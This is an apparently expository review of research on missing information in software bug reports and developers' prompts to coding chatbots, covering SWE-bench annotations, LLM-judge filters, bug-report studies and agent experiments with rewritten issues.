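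That overlap is weak evidence of how reliably people can identify an underspecified prompt, because it covers all four categories and two of them are hard to tell apart. In both, the test enforces something the prompt doesn't specify. The test is overly strict if that is an implementation detail, and the prompt is underspecified if it is a requirement. For example, whether the name of a new setting is a detail or a requirement depends on whether users will ever type it.

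### An automatic filter for 41,349 issues

Reviews like these are too expensive for the much larger collections that developers use to train models. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov and colleagues replaced human annotators with language models, called LLM judges. They adapted OpenAI's 2024 rubric into a prompt for three models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and kept an issue only if all three rated it clear enough to implement. The filter rejected 20% of the tasks, reducing them from 41,349 to 33,049.

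The researchers' comparison of different prompts and models gives reason to doubt how well this 20% matches human judgement. With the prompt they chose, which shows the judge the reference solution and the tests, a judge agreed with OpenAI's human labels on 65% of SWE-bench issues. A judge that called every issue clear would have agreed on about 62%, because the humans had flagged only 38.3%. Another prompt had the highest agreement, at 69%, but the researchers preferred theirs because it raised few false alarms. At least one human had also flagged 83% of the issues it rejected, but it caught few of the vague issues.

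The ablation doesn't appear to test the rule that the filter uses. If one objection is enough to reject an issue, three judges must catch at least as many vague issues as any one of them alone. But in the "consensus" result that Badertdinov and colleagues report, the share of human-flagged issues caught falls from 22% with one judge to 6% with three, while the share of flags that are correct rises from 76% to 88%. This would happen if the judges rejected an issue only when all three objected. The filter's real rule should catch more vague issues than these figures suggest, and also discard more clear ones.

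The rejection rate is also higher than the ablation suggests. A single judge with the chosen prompt flagged about 5% of SWE-bench issues, so three judges at that rate could reject at most about 15%. The other two judges may be stricter, or these issues, which come from about 4,000 projects in 20 programming languages, may be vaguer than those from SWE-bench's 12 Python projects. No human checked the individual tasks, so the rejection rate can't show whether the issues really are vaguer. Like SWE-bench, the collection leaves out issues that never led to a merged fix.

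Many of the tasks that passed still had gaps. Badertdinov and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b label tasks for specific faults, including names that appear only in the tests, essential information behind a link and unstated expected behaviour. They then compared results on clean and faulty tasks of similar size and language mix. Given three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of the clean tasks and 8% of the faulty ones, while GLM-4.7 solved 34% and 6%. Missing information doesn't explain all of the difference, because the faulty group could also include tasks whose tests break for unrelated reasons, and the labelling model had seen the tests and the reference solution.

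## Which details do issue writers leave out?

Knowing that an issue is vague doesn't tell anyone which detail to ask for. Long before anyone gave issues to AI systems, researchers studied which details were missing from bug reports written for human maintainers. Some sampled ordinary trackers at random, so their figures include reports that nobody fixed, which can't become SWE-bench tasks. In one of these samples, about two-thirds of the reports don't state what the software should have done, and about half don't explain how to reproduce the fault. Maintainers mind missing reproduction steps much more than a missing description of the expected behavior.

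### What bug reports contain

Chaparro, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Missing Information in Bug Descriptions*, read 2,912 bug reports from nine projects. They excluded feature requests and questions, and looked for the observed behaviour (what the software did), the expected behaviour (what it should have done) and the steps to reproduce the fault. Nearly all the reports described the observed behaviour, but only 22.1% contained all three parts.

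| Project | Reports | Observed behaviour | Expected behaviour | Steps to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker (GitHub tracker) | 336 | 93.5% | 33.6% | 61.6% |
| WordPress for Android (GitHub tracker) | 274 | 78.5% | 32.1% | 44.2% |
| Firefox (Bugzilla tracker, with a template) | 347 | 96.5% | 67.4% | 76.4% |
| All nine projects | 2,912 | 93.5% | 35.2% | 51.4% |

The two projects that use GitHub's tracker have rates close to the overall figures for expected behaviour and steps to reproduce. WordPress has the lowest rate for observed behaviour because its users often post a screenshot instead of describing the fault, and the annotators counted only text.

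The coders' other rules were strict too. They ignored titles, code, logs and error output, so a reporter who pasted a script that triggers the fault, with no description, would count as having given no steps. They counted the expected behaviour only if the reporter had stated it, so the SymPy report about `kernS` would have counted as lacking it. They also rejected "The system does not work" as too uninformative to count as observed behaviour. These rules probably make reports look less complete than a developer would find them.

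Two people coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. The two coders agreed on whether a report stated the expected behaviour in 85.5% of cases (an alpha of 0.68) and on whether it stated the steps in 76% (0.52). Both alphas are well above the 0.21 to 0.24 that Oliva and colleagues calculated for SWE-bench's severity labels, presumably because it is easier to see whether a report states something than to judge whether it states enough. Most disagreements came from oversights, but coders also differed over whether a single sentence like "when I click this, it crashes" was enough to count as steps.

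### What maintainers need and what reporters can supply

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed developers and bug reporters from Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, three large families of open-source projects. They asked developers which of sixteen possible report items they had used when fixing bugs and which three had helped most. They asked reporters which of the same items they had supplied and which three were the most difficult to provide. After discarding inconsistent answers, they had responses from 130 developers and 215 reporters.

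| Item | Developers who ranked it among the three most helpful | Reporters who ranked it among the three most difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the chain of function calls at the moment of a crash) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% |
| Screenshots | 26% | 8% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 3% |
| Code examples | 14% | 43% |
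| Version | 12% | 1% |
| Operating system | 4% | 1% |

Each percentage is a share of the people who had used or supplied that item. The three items developers valued most all take some work to provide. A test case, for example, is a small program or input that triggers the fault, and a user may need hours to isolate one.

Bettenburg and colleagues also ranked the items by how many reporters had supplied them, and compared this with the developers' ranking by helpfulness. The correlation was −0.035, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet when reporters picked the three items they thought developers needed most, the correlation with the developers' ranking was 0.839. Most reporters therefore knew what to include, and probably left items out because they were hard to obtain.

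These reporters were experienced, however. Each had filed at least 25 bug reports, and some said they had worked as developers on other projects. Someone filing a first report probably knows less about what helps. Developers in the survey had seen worse reports, including an Eclipse report whose only description was "wqqwqw". Their most common problem was incomplete information, and one wrote that the biggest causes of delay "are not wrong information, but absent information".

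In another part of the study, developers rated 289 reports from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), most often giving a 3 or a 4. The researchers concluded that developers generally agree about quality, because the standard deviation of the ratings exceeded 1.5 for only 8% of the reports. That test is lenient, since two developers who rated a report 2 and 4 would count as agreeing, with a standard deviation of at most 1.41. The result is therefore compatible with the wide disagreement among SWE-bench's annotators.

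Bettenburg and colleagues also analysed 50,000 reports from each of the three projects and found that reports with stack traces were significantly more likely to end in a fix. This may be because crashes get more attention than other faults. Whatever the cause, a benchmark built from resolved issues will contain a larger share of these reports than the tracker it came from.

### The questions maintainers ask back

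Maintainers also reveal what a report lacks when they reply to it. Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, collected the questions about a bug or its fix from 600 randomly chosen reports, half from Mozilla and half from Eclipse. They found 947 questions, 143 of which (15.1%) asked for information that the report should have contained:

| What the question asked for | Questions | Example |
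|---|---|---|
| Environment (build, operating system, installed software) | 51 | "Which operating system?" |
| Program output, such as a log or stack trace | 32 | "Talkback ID from crash?" |
| Steps to reproduce | 16 | "How do I actually reproduce this border problem?" |
| Tests and examples | 16 | "What are you trying? Get some real example of your code here" |
| Other information | 28 | "Could you provide a screenshot?" |

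People asked for missing information in at most 24% of the reports, and in fewer if some reports drew more than one such question. Of the reports that Chaparro and colleagues read, 78% lacked at least one of their three parts, so many of those omissions evidently didn't delay anyone. Still, more than 24% of the reports may have been underspecified, because a maintainer can ignore a hopeless report or close it without asking anything. Breu and colleagues also classed another 114 questions as clarification, some from developers who couldn't tell what the problem was, and another 42 as debugging, which asked someone to try something and report the result.

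Questions about the environment were three times as common as questions about the steps to reproduce, although the developers Bettenburg surveyed rated the steps far more helpful than the version or operating system. A build number takes seconds to request and supply. Steps take longer, and about half of reports already include them. The number of questions about a detail therefore reflects how often it is missing and how easy it is to ask for, as well as how much it matters.

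None of the groups in the table is about expected behaviour, which reporters leave out most often. A few questions elsewhere in the catalogue concern it, such as "What should the path have been?" and five about whether something was a bug or a feature. The largest group of all, with 240 questions, was about how to correct the fault, and many of these were proposals to other developers, such as "Do we want to change all 'click' to 'choose'?" Reporters often can't supply the right behaviour because the project hasn't chosen it yet, as with the `copy` parameter in scikit-learn.

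Developers who asked for missing information didn't always get it. Only 89 of their 143 requests (62%) got any reply, and Breu and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were useful. In Mozilla's tracker, half of all questions to users went unanswered. On one report, developers asked the reporter six questions, heard nothing for several months, and closed the report after guessing that the problem had gone away. On another, a developer warned that the team might have to close the report if the reporter didn't respond. The reporter then answered some of the questions, and the team quickly resolved the bug.

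The comments that SWE-bench's annotators couldn't read would probably have filled some of the gaps they saw. But in these two trackers, more than a third of requests for missing information did not produce any.

Karim's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Recommending Key Features to Improve Bug Management Process*, identifies five details that reporters often omit at first and developers then require: steps to reproduce, test cases, code examples, stack traces and expected behaviour. Bettenburg's reporters found the first four hardest to provide, but almost none of them found expected behaviour difficult to write down.

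### Whether templates help

Maintainers have asked for better issue forms. *Assessing the Quality of the Steps to Reproduce in Bug Reports* (Chaparro et al., 2019) quotes a letter to GitHub in which developers from more than 1,300 open-source projects complained that issues were often "missing crucial information like reproduction steps". GitHub now lets a project supply a template that puts headings such as "Expected behaviour" in the box where the user types.

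Firefox, which tracks bugs in Bugzilla rather than GitHub, offers some evidence that templates get writers to include more details. Its template asked for all three of the parts that Chaparro and colleagues counted. Firefox reports stated the expected behaviour 67.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the other eight projects together, and gave steps to reproduce the bug 76.4% of the time, compared with 48.1%. Chaparro and colleagues attribute the difference to the template.

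A comparison between projects can't show that Firefox's template made its reports more complete, because Firefox may also have had more practised reporters or stricter maintainers. LibreOffice, an office suite that also uses Bugzilla, had steps in 72.8% of its reports, nearly as many as Firefox. But only 36.9% of LibreOffice's reports stated the expected behaviour, and only Firefox did better. So Firefox stood out mainly for stating the expected behaviour, which reporters find easy to provide. We would expect this if a heading reminds reporters to include information but doesn't make the information easier to find out. Comparing reports from one project before and after it introduced a template would be a better test.

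Even with the template, about a third of the Firefox reports didn't state the expected behaviour, and almost a quarter had no steps to reproduce the bug. Chaparro and colleagues counted only whether reports included steps, but the steps given can be unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, as *Assessing the Quality of the Steps to Reproduce in Bug Reports* notes.

### What SWE-bench's annotators found missing

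SWE-bench's annotators had to explain their severity labels in writing, so their notes show what they thought was missing from an issue. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) analysed these notes for 112 issues labelled 2 or 3. Two of the researchers coded the first 30 issues separately, compared results and then coded the rest in batches. They arrived at six categories of information and needed no others for 50 further issues.

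| Missing information | Share of the 112 issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% or 33% | No stack trace to show where the code crashes |
| Expected behaviour | 33% or 65% | No statement of the correct return value |
| Implementation details | 37% | Unclear whether to change existing logic or start from scratch |
| External references | 15% | A link to documentation that the reader can't open |
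| Reproduction steps | 12% | No command that triggers the bug |
| Version or environment | 3% | No version number for the dependency that has the bug |

The shares add up to 165%, so an issue lacked 1.65 of these categories on average.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the first two rows. In its table of categories, error information is missing from 65% of the issues and expected behaviour from 33%. Its discussion of the results swaps the two figures, and a later section on training also gives 65% for expected behaviour. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference, gives neither figure.

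The version in the text is slightly more likely to be right, because the researchers repeat it and build an argument on it. It also resembles the pattern in ordinary issue trackers, where reporters omit the expected behaviour far more often than the observed behaviour. But this resemblance is weak evidence, because the 112 issues are an unusual group that annotators had singled out as vague. Of the five issues the paper prints with their codes, four lack expected behaviour and three lack error information, but five issues are too few to settle which version is right.

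Those five examples also show that the categories fit loosely. One is a feature request to let Django users put placeholders in the names of constraints and indexes, so there was no error to report. The annotator still complained that the description didn't mention "the actual issue and error", and the researchers coded error information as missing. In another Django issue, the reporter quoted a warning about two conflicting files. The annotator objected that the warning was misleading, because the real problem was the order of one of those files and a third. The researchers again coded error information as missing, though the reporter had supplied the error and the annotator wanted a diagnosis.

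Reproduction steps are missing from about half of the reports in ordinary trackers, but annotators complained about missing steps in only 12% of these SWE-bench issues. The figures differ partly because Chaparro and colleagues recorded whether the steps were there, while the SWE-bench annotators explained what would stop an engineer, and an engineer with the code can often work out how to trigger a fault. The selection of resolved issues probably contributes to the gap too. Engineers seldom have to ask which release the reporter was using, because SWE-bench supplies the code from just before the fix.

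Annotators mentioned missing implementation details in 37% of the issues, even though reporters aren't normally responsible for designing the fix. Bettenburg and colleagues left these details out of their sixteen items for that reason, and OpenAI's scale also lets the engineer work out how to solve the problem. The annotators had already seen the pull request, and many of the vague issues came with tests that required a particular solution, so some of these complaints may be about details needed only to pass the tests.

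### Hiding details from a coding agent

To find out which categories affect an agent's success, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had judged clear. GPT-5 labelled which of the six categories each issue contained, then wrote three incomplete versions of each issue, leaving out a random selection of those categories. The researchers tested an agent on a random sample of 700 of these versions, each missing one to three categories. The agent used Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, and could take up to 30 steps.

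Hiding up to three kinds of information reduced the agent's success rate by almost half, from 43.8% of tasks with the original issues to 23.7% with the rewrites.

Some of that loss may come from the way GPT-5 rewrote the issues. The paper's worked example is an issue from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user adds a structured array to a `Table`, Astropy converts it into a type called `NdarrayMixin`. The writer thinks this conversion is no longer necessary, and proposes warning users now and removing it in version 5.2. GPT-5 was supposed to hide the version, the external references and the expected behaviour, and to keep the implementation details. The plan to add a warning and remove the code was an implementation detail, but it was also expected behaviour, so GPT-5 left it out. GPT-5 also replaced `Table` with "the tabular container" and omitted the name `NdarrayMixin`, so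 an agent would not have the most useful search terms. The new version ends by asking whether the conversion is still needed, although the original writer thought it wasn't.

The labels in this example have a related fault. GPT-5 was given the issue, the reference solution and the tests, and it cited a change from that solution as evidence that the issue contained implementation details. An issue can therefore be labelled as containing information its writer never gave. The researchers checked 50 rewrites by hand for omitted categories, preserved information and plausibility, but the published example shows how hard it is to remove only one category.

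Another result suggests that most of the drop in success came from lost information. On 250 of the rewritten issues, the agent solved 22.4% without help, compared with 41.6% when it had the original text. Answers from a simulated user who could see the original raised success to 36.8% with the best set of questions. That made up three-quarters of the difference, even though the agent still had the reworded issue. Real users might know less than the simulated one, who had a complete report.

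### Which category mattered most

Each rewrite could hide several categories at once, so the researchers divided the loss between them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among a team. Suppose an agent solves 10% of tasks with neither error information nor reproduction steps, 30% with only the error information, 15% with only the steps, and 45% with both. Error information adds 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added after the steps, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The steps add 5 or 15 points, so their value is 10. Together, the two values account for the whole gain of 35 points. Six categories can be added in 720 different orders, and the average is taken over all of them.

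Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied this method to predictions. They trained three kinds of statistical model to predict whether the agent would succeed, using only which categories the rewrite had kept. They then calculated how much each category moved the prediction for each task, ignored whether it moved up or down, and averaged the results. The paper states four of the values, and the other two follow approximately from weights that the researchers derived from them:

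| Category | Average effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Error information | 0.183 |
| Implementation details | 0.098 |
| Version or environment | about 0.088 |
| Reproduction steps | about 0.077 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.057 |
| External references | 0.036 |

The size of a value depends on both how much a category affects success and how often the rewrites hid it, so 0.183 for error information doesn't mean that hiding it lowers the success rate by 18.3 percentage points. In the simplest linear model, if a category changes the chance of success by *b* and remains in a share *p* of the rewrites, its average effect is 2*bp*(1 − *p*). A category that changes the chance of success by 20 points would score 0.10 if half of the rewrites hid it, but 0.036 if only a tenth did. A low value can therefore mean that a category matters little or that the rewrites rarely hid it.

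The ranking is also uncertain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data to estimate 95% confidence intervals, which overlapped across categories. They therefore describe the order as "an indicative trend rather than a statistically significant ranking", although their conclusion calls it a clear hierarchy.

The accuracy check on the predictive models is another reason for caution. The researchers report that all three were more than 80% accurate, compared with 52% for a model that always predicts the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76.3% of the rewrites, so always predicting failure should have been right 76.3% of the time. Unless the researchers ran this check on different data, the three models may have been only a few percentage points more accurate than that, in which case their Shapley values would describe a weak pattern.

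Error information probably ranks first partly because the researchers defined it broadly. They suggest that stack traces and error messages help an agent find the faulty code, which is plausible and matches what human developers told Bettenburg and colleagues. However, the instructions to GPT-5 defined error information as what is going wrong, why it is wrong and how anyone knows, including "any description of problematic behavior". Removing all of that takes away the main subject of a bug report, so a large effect isn't evidence that stack traces in particular are so valuable. GPT-5 could, however, leave a vague description if the issue would otherwise seem unnatural.

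### Common gaps and costly gaps

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information most often missing from issues isn't necessarily the information that matters most to an agent. Their main example is expected behaviour, which they describe as the most common gap, although it ranks fifth of six for its effect on success. If the figures in their table are correct and this description is wrong, the example doesn't support their conclusion, because error information is both the most common gap and the most damaging. The main remaining evidence would be the version or environment, which was missing from only 3% of the vague issues but ranked third for its effect.

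Older research supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the disputed figures. Reporters left out the expected behaviour in 65% of the reports that Chaparro and colleagues read, but only 22% of the developers who had used that information ranked it among the three most helpful items. Reporters left out the steps to reproduce less often, in 49% of reports, and 83% of developers ranked those steps among the most helpful items. A developer who knows what went wrong can usually infer what should have happened, but may be unable to work out which sequence of clicks caused a crash.

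Expected behaviour can still be decisive in a particular report, and in the deletion experiment by Kim and colleagues it mattered more than the steps or the environment. But both experiments deleted details that somebody had thought worth writing down. People probably state the expected behaviour more often when it isn't obvious, and leave it out when the fault is a plain crash. If so, deleting it from a report that included it does more harm than its absence does in a report that never had it. Multiplying the 65% of reports that lack it by the loss in a deletion experiment would then overestimate how many fixes fail because it is missing.

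## How often do developers' questions to a chatbot lack needed information?

In the main study of how often developers leave out information that a browser chatbot needs, Ehsani and colleagues found that about 28% of prompts to ChatGPT lacked such information. That figure combines conversations linked from open GitHub issues, where the rate was 44.6%, with those linked from closed issues, where it was 12.6%. Developers had chosen to publish all of these conversations, so the rate may be different in conversations they kept private.

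### The DevGPT collection

In late May 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users create public links to their conversations, and developers started posting these links on GitHub to propose solutions or illustrate a point. For *DevGPT*, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) collected the links from GitHub and Hacker News, a technology forum, at nine points between July and October 2023. Their collection contains 3,794 different links and 29,778 prompts with ChatGPT's replies.

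DevGPT records how people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a browser. Current models are much stronger and might succeed despite some of the missing information that made these two fail. More than half of DevGPT's links to conversations came from code files, and those conversations supplied 77% of the prompts. Ehsani and colleagues used only the 636 links that people had posted in issues. After removing duplicates and non-English conversations, they had 433 from 400 issues.

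### What the annotators found

Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 50 conversations. Their agreement on the gaps was 0.62, measured by Cohen's kappa, a statistic similar to alpha. They refined the categories, labelled those 50 again along with 50 new ones, and reached a kappa of 0.84. They then divided up the other 333 conversations, so only one person labelled each.

The final kappa is based partly on conversations that the two raters had already discussed, but it is still far above the 0.21 to 0.24 for SWE-bench's severity labels.

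| Gap | Example | Open issues (749 prompts) | Closed issues (849 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How to make a Python library "suspend-aware", without saying what the library does | 262 (35.0%) | 77 (9.1%) |
| Unclear instructions | A garbled question about running everything together on a website | 66 (8.8%) | 12 (1.4%) |
| Multiple context | Python in a website, Python inside HTML and a Flask web server, all in one conversation | 45 (6.0%) | 3 (0.4%) |
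| Missing specification | A request for code that doesn't name the programming language | 37 (4.9%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| At least one gap | | 334 (44.6%) | 107 (12.6%) |

A prompt can have several gaps, so the 334 prompts with gaps in open issues received 410 labels across the four types. Ehsani and colleagues probably counted labels instead of prompts in the abstract of the paper's first version, from January 2025. It gave the rates as 54.7% and 13.2%, exactly the percentages you get by dividing the 410 and 112 labels by the number of prompts. The revised paper has 44.6% and 12.6%, but the group's follow-up, *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), still puts the share of prompts with gaps at over 54%, without mentioning that this figure was only for open issues.

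Missing context was the most common gap in both groups and affected 77% of all prompts with a gap. In the conversation about the suspend-aware library, ChatGPT filled in the missing details with calls to functions that don't exist.

### Counting conversations instead of prompts

Prompts from open issues were nearly four times as likely to lack context as prompts from closed ones. The difference was smaller for whole conversations, where 89 of the 171 from open issues (52%) lacked context at some point, compared with 56 of the 262 from closed issues (21%). Overall, a third of the conversations lacked context at some point.

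The two comparisons differ because the gaps lasted longer in open issues. When a conversation from an open issue lacked context, an average of 2.9 of its prompts had that label, compared with 1.4 in closed issues. The annotators judged each later prompt by the new information it added, so a gap the developer never filled could count several times.

Many of the labels may also come from a few long conversations. The table's examples of unclear instructions and multiple context are both about running Python on a website, and may come from the same conversation. In open issues, 43 of the 45 multiple-context labels and 43 of the 66 unclear-instructions labels come from conversations where the developer worked through a problem step by step. The longest conversation from an open issue had 42 prompts, so one developer could account for most of both groups. Even if all 42 prompts had gaps, removing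 them would only lower the rate for open issues from 44.6% to about 41%.

### Whether developers filled the gaps

Some developers supplied the missing information later. Among the conversations that lacked context, 25 of the 56 from closed issues (45%) ended without any gaps, compared with 17 of the 89 from open issues (19%). Among those that lacked specifications, 8 of the 15 from closed issues and 4 of the 20 from open issues ended without gaps.

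In one conversation from a closed issue, a developer asked ChatGPT for Python code to merge rows from different tables in an SQLite database. The first answer was inadequate. In their next message, the developer pasted in the definition of one of the tables, which showed columns ChatGPT couldn't have known about, and the next answer was what they needed.

Ehsani and colleagues conclude that developers in closed issues made more effort to provide context. That may be true, but some developers had no need to continue the conversation. Half of the conversations in each group had no more than two prompts, and if a conversation's only prompt has a gap, the conversation ends with one. A developer might also have recognized the problem from a poor answer and fixed it without writing back. Issues could be closed even when a gap remained, as more than half of the closed-issue conversations that lacked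 context still had one at the end.

### Did the gaps keep issues open?

Ehsani and colleagues assumed that a conversation had helped if its issue was closed and hadn't if the issue was open. This is a weak measure because maintainers can close an issue as a duplicate, fix it without using ChatGPT's answer, or leave it open for lack of time. The researchers acknowledge that other help may have resolved some of the closed issues.

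They also assumed that every conversation was relevant to its issue because somebody had posted it there. In the follow-up, Ehsani and colleagues checked 876 conversations shared between January 2023 and April 2024 and found that 190 (22%) had nothing to do with resolving the issue. In some cases, people were only reporting that a link didn't work.

They judged the other 686 from evidence in the issue thread and the project's code, such as a grateful comment, an approving emoji or a code change that used ChatGPT's suggestion. By this standard, 428 conversations (62%) were helpful. The true share may be higher. They classed 101 of the other 258 conversations as unhelpful only because they found no sign that anyone had used the suggested code, but a developer might have learned something from that code and then written their own. Even so, this is a much better measure than whether the issue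 was closed, and comparing it with the gap labels would better test whether gaps matter.

Differences in difficulty could explain part of the difference between open and closed issues. A crash that happens only occasionally is hard to describe and hard to fix, so its issue may stay open whatever the developer tells ChatGPT. The first study didn't account for difficulty. In the follow-up, the researchers concluded that ChatGPT helped more with simpler issues, but their measurements are mixed. Issues with helpful conversations involved fewer developers, which suggests they were simpler. However, their average resolution time was almost the same as for the other issues, and their average code change was more than three times as large.

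Wrong answers can also lead to gaps in later prompts. After two of them, a developer may just type "still broken", which an annotator could reasonably mark as missing context. The annotators could also usually see whether the issue was open, which might have influenced their labels. To check, they relabelled 50 conversations with the status hidden and found additional gaps in only four. This is somewhat reassuring, although they may have remembered the conversations.

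Ehsani and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict whether an issue was closed from 14 features of the developer's prompts, including spelling mistakes, readability and the number of code snippets. It was right 62% of the time, barely better than the 60.5% it would have scored by always guessing "closed". The median conversation contained 54 words from the developer in open issues and 53 in closed ones. The model's result suggests that simple measures of a prompt's text can't replace reading it. It isn't strong evidence that gaps are harmless, because the model didn't use the annotators' labels.

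Longer prompts weren't better in the follow-up either. Developers wrote more in unhelpful conversations than in helpful ones, and their code snippets were larger on average. ChatGPT did worst at explaining code, where 15 of 26 conversations were unhelpful. In many of those, the developer had pasted code without enough information about the project or the issue. A short request can also fail because one word is ambiguous. One developer asked ChatGPT to "create load generator in go", got an irrelevant answer, and had to add "I mean CPU load".

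### Which conversations people share

People usually post a link to a conversation to help someone, so they probably share more of the conversations that went well. Some people did link to unhelpful ones, but conversations that a developer abandoned after a vague question and a useless answer are probably less likely to appear on GitHub. If so, 28% is too low for chatbot use in general.

There is also reason to think the figure is too high. These conversations are about problems raised in a project's issue tracker, and such problems often depend on details of the project. Developers also ask chatbots many one-sentence questions that need no context, such as how to reverse a list in Python, but they have little reason to post the answers in an issue.

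### Why developers send another prompt

Ehsani and colleagues based their categories on Mondal, Bappon and Roy's *Enhancing User Interaction in ChatGPT* (2024), which examined why developers needed several prompts to get help with an issue. According to Ehsani and colleagues, that study identified 11 kinds of gap in 85 conversations, and the most common were missing specifications and requests for additional functionality.

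Only the first of these means that the original request was incomplete. A developer who gets a working script and then asks for a progress bar may have thought of it only after seeing the script run. Ehsani and colleagues dropped eight of the 11 categories, including additional functionality and mistakes in ChatGPT's replies. Counting every follow-up prompt as a sign of an underspecified request would therefore greatly overestimate how often requests lack needed information.

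A newer and much larger collection doesn't depend on what people choose to share. For CodeChat, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, took 587,568 conversations from WildChat, a set of logs from public chatbot services that ran OpenAI's models. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and the models range from GPT-3.5 to o1. (The paper compares this with 29,778 conversations in DevGPT, but that is DevGPT's number of prompts.)

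CodeChat doesn't yet provide an estimate of how often prompts lack information. Zhong and colleagues used Mondal's categories to label why developers sent each follow-up prompt in 383 conversations. All of these conversations were about automating business tools, the topic with the longest conversations on average. They report the most common sequences of three reasons, but not how often each reason occurred. The most common sequence was three changes of use case in a row, at 16.0%, and every other sequence was below 3%.

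Missing specifications ranked first in Mondal and colleagues' study but made up only 57 of the 522 labels in Ehsani's, possibly because the two studies define the term differently. In the list that Zhong and colleagues adapted from Mondal's, a missing specification is any lack of "explicit requirements or key information". Ehsani's definition covers only technical facts such as the programming language, so some of the same gaps would count as missing context instead.

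Follow-up prompts also can't reveal missing information in the 81% of CodeChat conversations that had only one prompt. Some of those developers got what they needed, and others gave up. The collection leaves out some vague requests because Zhong and colleagues kept a conversation only if the chatbot had written a block of code in a named language. If someone typed "fix my app" and left when the chatbot asked to see the code, the conversation would not be in CodeChat.

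### A lower estimate from logged chats

For *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 378 logged coding conversations with more than one prompt from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection covering 25 models. Four researchers with doctorates labelled 80 of them, and four graduate students labelled the rest. They classed 3.84% as having ambiguous instructions and 4.39% as having incomplete ones.

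An instruction was ambiguous if it had several possible interpretations. One user asked for "a streaming API client" in the language Go, which could mean any of several ways of receiving data continuously from a server. An instruction was incomplete if the chatbot could not reach a unique, correct solution without making assumptions. Another user asked for a database table called `Asst_referee_mast` but didn't list its columns. The chatbot guessed that the third column held the name of each referee's country, but the data the user then pasted in had numeric country codes in that column.

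Even if the two categories never overlapped, they would add up to only 8.2%, less than a third of the 28% in Ehsani's study. Ehsani's standard was stricter, because the annotators also marked prompts that left out background such as previous attempts, while Zhang and colleagues asked only whether the chatbot would have to guess.

However, it is unclear what the 8.2% is a share of. It may be a share of exchanges, since the annotators labelled each one separately. It doesn't appear to be a share of the 378 conversations, because neither 3.84% nor 4.39% of 378 is a whole number. It can't be a share of all the problems found either, because the rates for Zhang and colleagues' nine categories of problem add up to about 105%.

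The labelling is also hard to follow. The paper's description of the annotation process includes seven categories, all apparently about the chatbot's mistakes, but the results have nine, including the two about the user's request. If the annotators were mainly looking for the chatbot's mistakes, they may have overlooked gaps in what the user wrote. The paper also reports even lower rates, between 0.3% and 3.3% for each of these two categories, when GPT-4 played the user.

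### General questions to a chatbot

A study of general chatbot use found a figure closer to Ehsani's. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 600 random queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% were severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked something important and would be difficult to answer well without it. That figure excludes queries that lacked less important details but could still get a good answer, which the classifier put in a separate category.

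These queries were not specifically about programming. One person wanted parking "near 72nd St" without naming the city, and another wrote that a friend barely talked to them anymore and they didn't know why. Programmers can often paste in an error message that contains most of what the chatbot needs, but someone asking about a troubled friendship has nothing similar to paste. The 23% and 28% figures are therefore probably close by coincidence.

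With 600 queries, sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way, so the classifier's accuracy is a bigger source of uncertainty. Herlihy and colleagues tested it on artificial queries, which may be easier to classify than real ones. They also excluded queries of one or two words, some of which were probably among the vaguest. Many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts, and the researchers expected beginners to leave out more information.

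## How do developers word requests to assistants that can read their code?

Most of the faulty ChatGPT prompts that Ehsani and colleagues read lacked context. Developers can leave out more context when the assistant can open the project's files, and logs of real sessions suggest that many do. In one large collection, a third of messages are 50 characters or shorter.

The papers on these logs report counts of short messages, corrections and complaints. These are all related to underspecification, but none of them shows how often a request lacked information the assistant needed.

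### Messages to Cursor and Copilot

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. The messages come from 11,579 sessions in 1,300 projects.

Tang and colleagues found the sessions through SpecStory, a tool that saves each chat as a text file in a folder of the project. Some developers upload that folder to GitHub along with their code. In March 2026, the researchers searched GitHub for the folder's name and downloaded the chats, which date back to September 2024. They removed 3,512 duplicates, mostly backup copies. They also left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, such as Claude Code, because those logs mix the developer's messages with tool output.

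To describe what developers were trying to do, three of the researchers drew up 20 labels for the intent behind a message, and a message could have more than one. GPT-5 mini then labelled every message. It also saw the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply, since "still stuck" means little without them. These were some of the most common labels:

| What the message did | Share of messages |
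|---|---|
| Asked for a change to existing or unfinished code | 24.8% |
| Described a malfunction in words | 14.8% |
| Pasted an error log | 8.8% |
| Supplied information | 8.5% |
| Redirected the assistant when its code ran but missed the developer's intent | 7.2% |
| Asked for something new | 5.9% |
| Told the assistant to continue | 5.5% |

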